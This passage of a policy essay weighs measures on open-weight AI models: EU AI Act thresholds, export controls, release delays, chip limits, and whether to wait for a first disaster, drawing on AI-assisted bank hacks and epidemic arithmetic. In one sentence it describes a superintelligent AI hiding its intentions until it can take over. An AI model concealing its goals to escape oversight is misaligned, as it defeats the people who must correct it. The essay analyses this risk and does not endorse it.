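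The EU's AI Act already applies to open-weight models, but it exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under an open licence. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, whether the model is open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

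A threshold based on training compute can miss models that deserve attention. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the chips' rated speed for ordinary training, about 10^15 operations a second, that comes to at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Yet OpenAI thought the model warranted worst-case testing. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk and can order its developer to withdraw it from the market, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

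### The policy choices and what they assume about the lag

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They were unavailable for 18 days. No government could cause a similar shutdown of Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, so the main policies differ mostly in how they can affect models that have not yet been published.

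Opponents of restricting open weights don't have to believe that the lag is long. If defenders gain as much as attackers from an open model, a short lag does little harm. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that limits on American models send customers to Chinese ones, and cites the 18-day shutdown as an example. This is a good argument against making American models unreliable, but it doesn't show that slow-moving defenders such as hospitals gain as much from open models as criminals do.

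Testing open models before release works best when they trail closed models by enough for testers to learn from the closed ones which abilities are dangerous. It also depends on somebody being able to stop the release of a model that fails. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with developers sharing a model more widely as they demonstrate that it is safe. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it too.

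A test must also allow for later improvements. Z.AI more than doubled its model's exploit-building score in about two months without changing the base model, so GLM-5.2 could have passed a test in June and become a much better hacking tool by August. Defenders can still use test results to learn what to prepare for, even though a released model can't be recalled.

Each month that a developer delays releasing an open model gives defenders another month to prepare, provided that they can use the closed models or get early access to the open one. But this extra time ends as soon as any other developer publishes a comparable model. Suppose one developer is two months behind the best closed models and another is six months behind. If the first waits three extra months, defenders have five months instead of two. If it waits a year, they have only six, because the second developer will have published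 by then. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which was too short to test whether longer delays would help.

**Limits on use.** Disclosure rules and bans on federal use have almost no effect on the lag. They may reduce what American hosting companies pay Moonshot, but someone who runs a downloaded model privately usually pays its developer nothing. Of the five policies, this one has the most effect on existing copies, though mainly on those held by law-abiding organisations. It can work without a ban. The coding company Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The policy is a reasonable response to worries about dependence on China or hidden faults in the models, but it is poorly targeted at people who would misuse them.

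**Limits on chips.** These assume that computing power largely determines how far behind Chinese developers are. Miller writes that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of the AI computing that Chinese technology companies use, and that the share could reach a third next year. Suppose a developer lost all of it, and that a year's progress is worth a fourfold increase in computing, as in the earlier estimate for the tenfold gap. The setback would be

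12 × ln(1 / (1 − share lost)) / ln 4 months,

or about two months for a fifth and three and a half for a third. Moonshot would suffer more than developers that use Huawei's chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

Chip limits have little effect on published models, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Under the new rule, a Chinese company could rent up to 330 advanced chips without the data centre needing a licence, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for running Kimi K3. Most customers elsewhere can rent as many as they like. The amount of extra lag needed is also unclear. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.

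### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but opposes spending effort on a ban now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people should fight for early action only where "waiting until the first foreshock would be too late." This applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but not to criminal hacking, because governments can respond after the first serious damage.

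His reasoning is partly political. The coalition for open weights is strong and sincere, so safety advocates who attacked it would use up their goodwill and probably still lose. He would rather they published an honest prediction, waited, and saved their influence for dangers that allow no second chance. They could still support policies that are worthwhile for other reasons and happen to hurt open weights, as long as they admitted the damage. He also takes the benefits seriously, since an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. He thinks the supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong about the risks.

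Starting in late September, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates break-ins, along with the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6. President Lee Jae Myung said AI now let people hack easily without specialised skills.

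*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the authorities considered relaxing rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use stronger AI defences. They did not respond by calling for a ban. The American committees cited the breaches as an early warning, but two months later no major government had banned open weights. This is only weak evidence against Alexander, who expected billions of dollars in damage before governments acted, but it does suggest that the first warning may be too small, or involve too many different tools, to produce the reaction he predicts.

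The strongest objection is that the first biological attack may not be limited. Alexander's answer, that deadliness will double before it grows a thousandfold, relies on the example of an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so doubling the effectiveness of an attack roughly doubles the deaths. Contagious diseases behave differently. Let R be the average number of people whom each patient infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads on average to a total of

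1 / (1 − R) cases.

If each case infects 0.9 other people on average (an R of 0.9), a single case leads to an average of ten cases in total. If R doubles to 1.8 and nobody intervenes, the tenth round of infections after a single case includes about 360 people, and the twentieth about 127,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that AI could help an amateur make a disease spread more easily. But doubling R could turn a small outbreak into a pandemic, with no minor disaster in between.

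Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, as Alexander says, but one exceptional attack with a contagious disease could do more harm than all the others combined.

His own condition for early action therefore seems to cover contagious diseases, even if it excludes hacking. Some early action, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, wouldn't restrict open weights. Governments can start screening at any time, and it works against people using old models as well as new ones. But developers have to filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data before they publish the model. Any capable model released unfiltered while governments wait for a warning will still be available after they get one.
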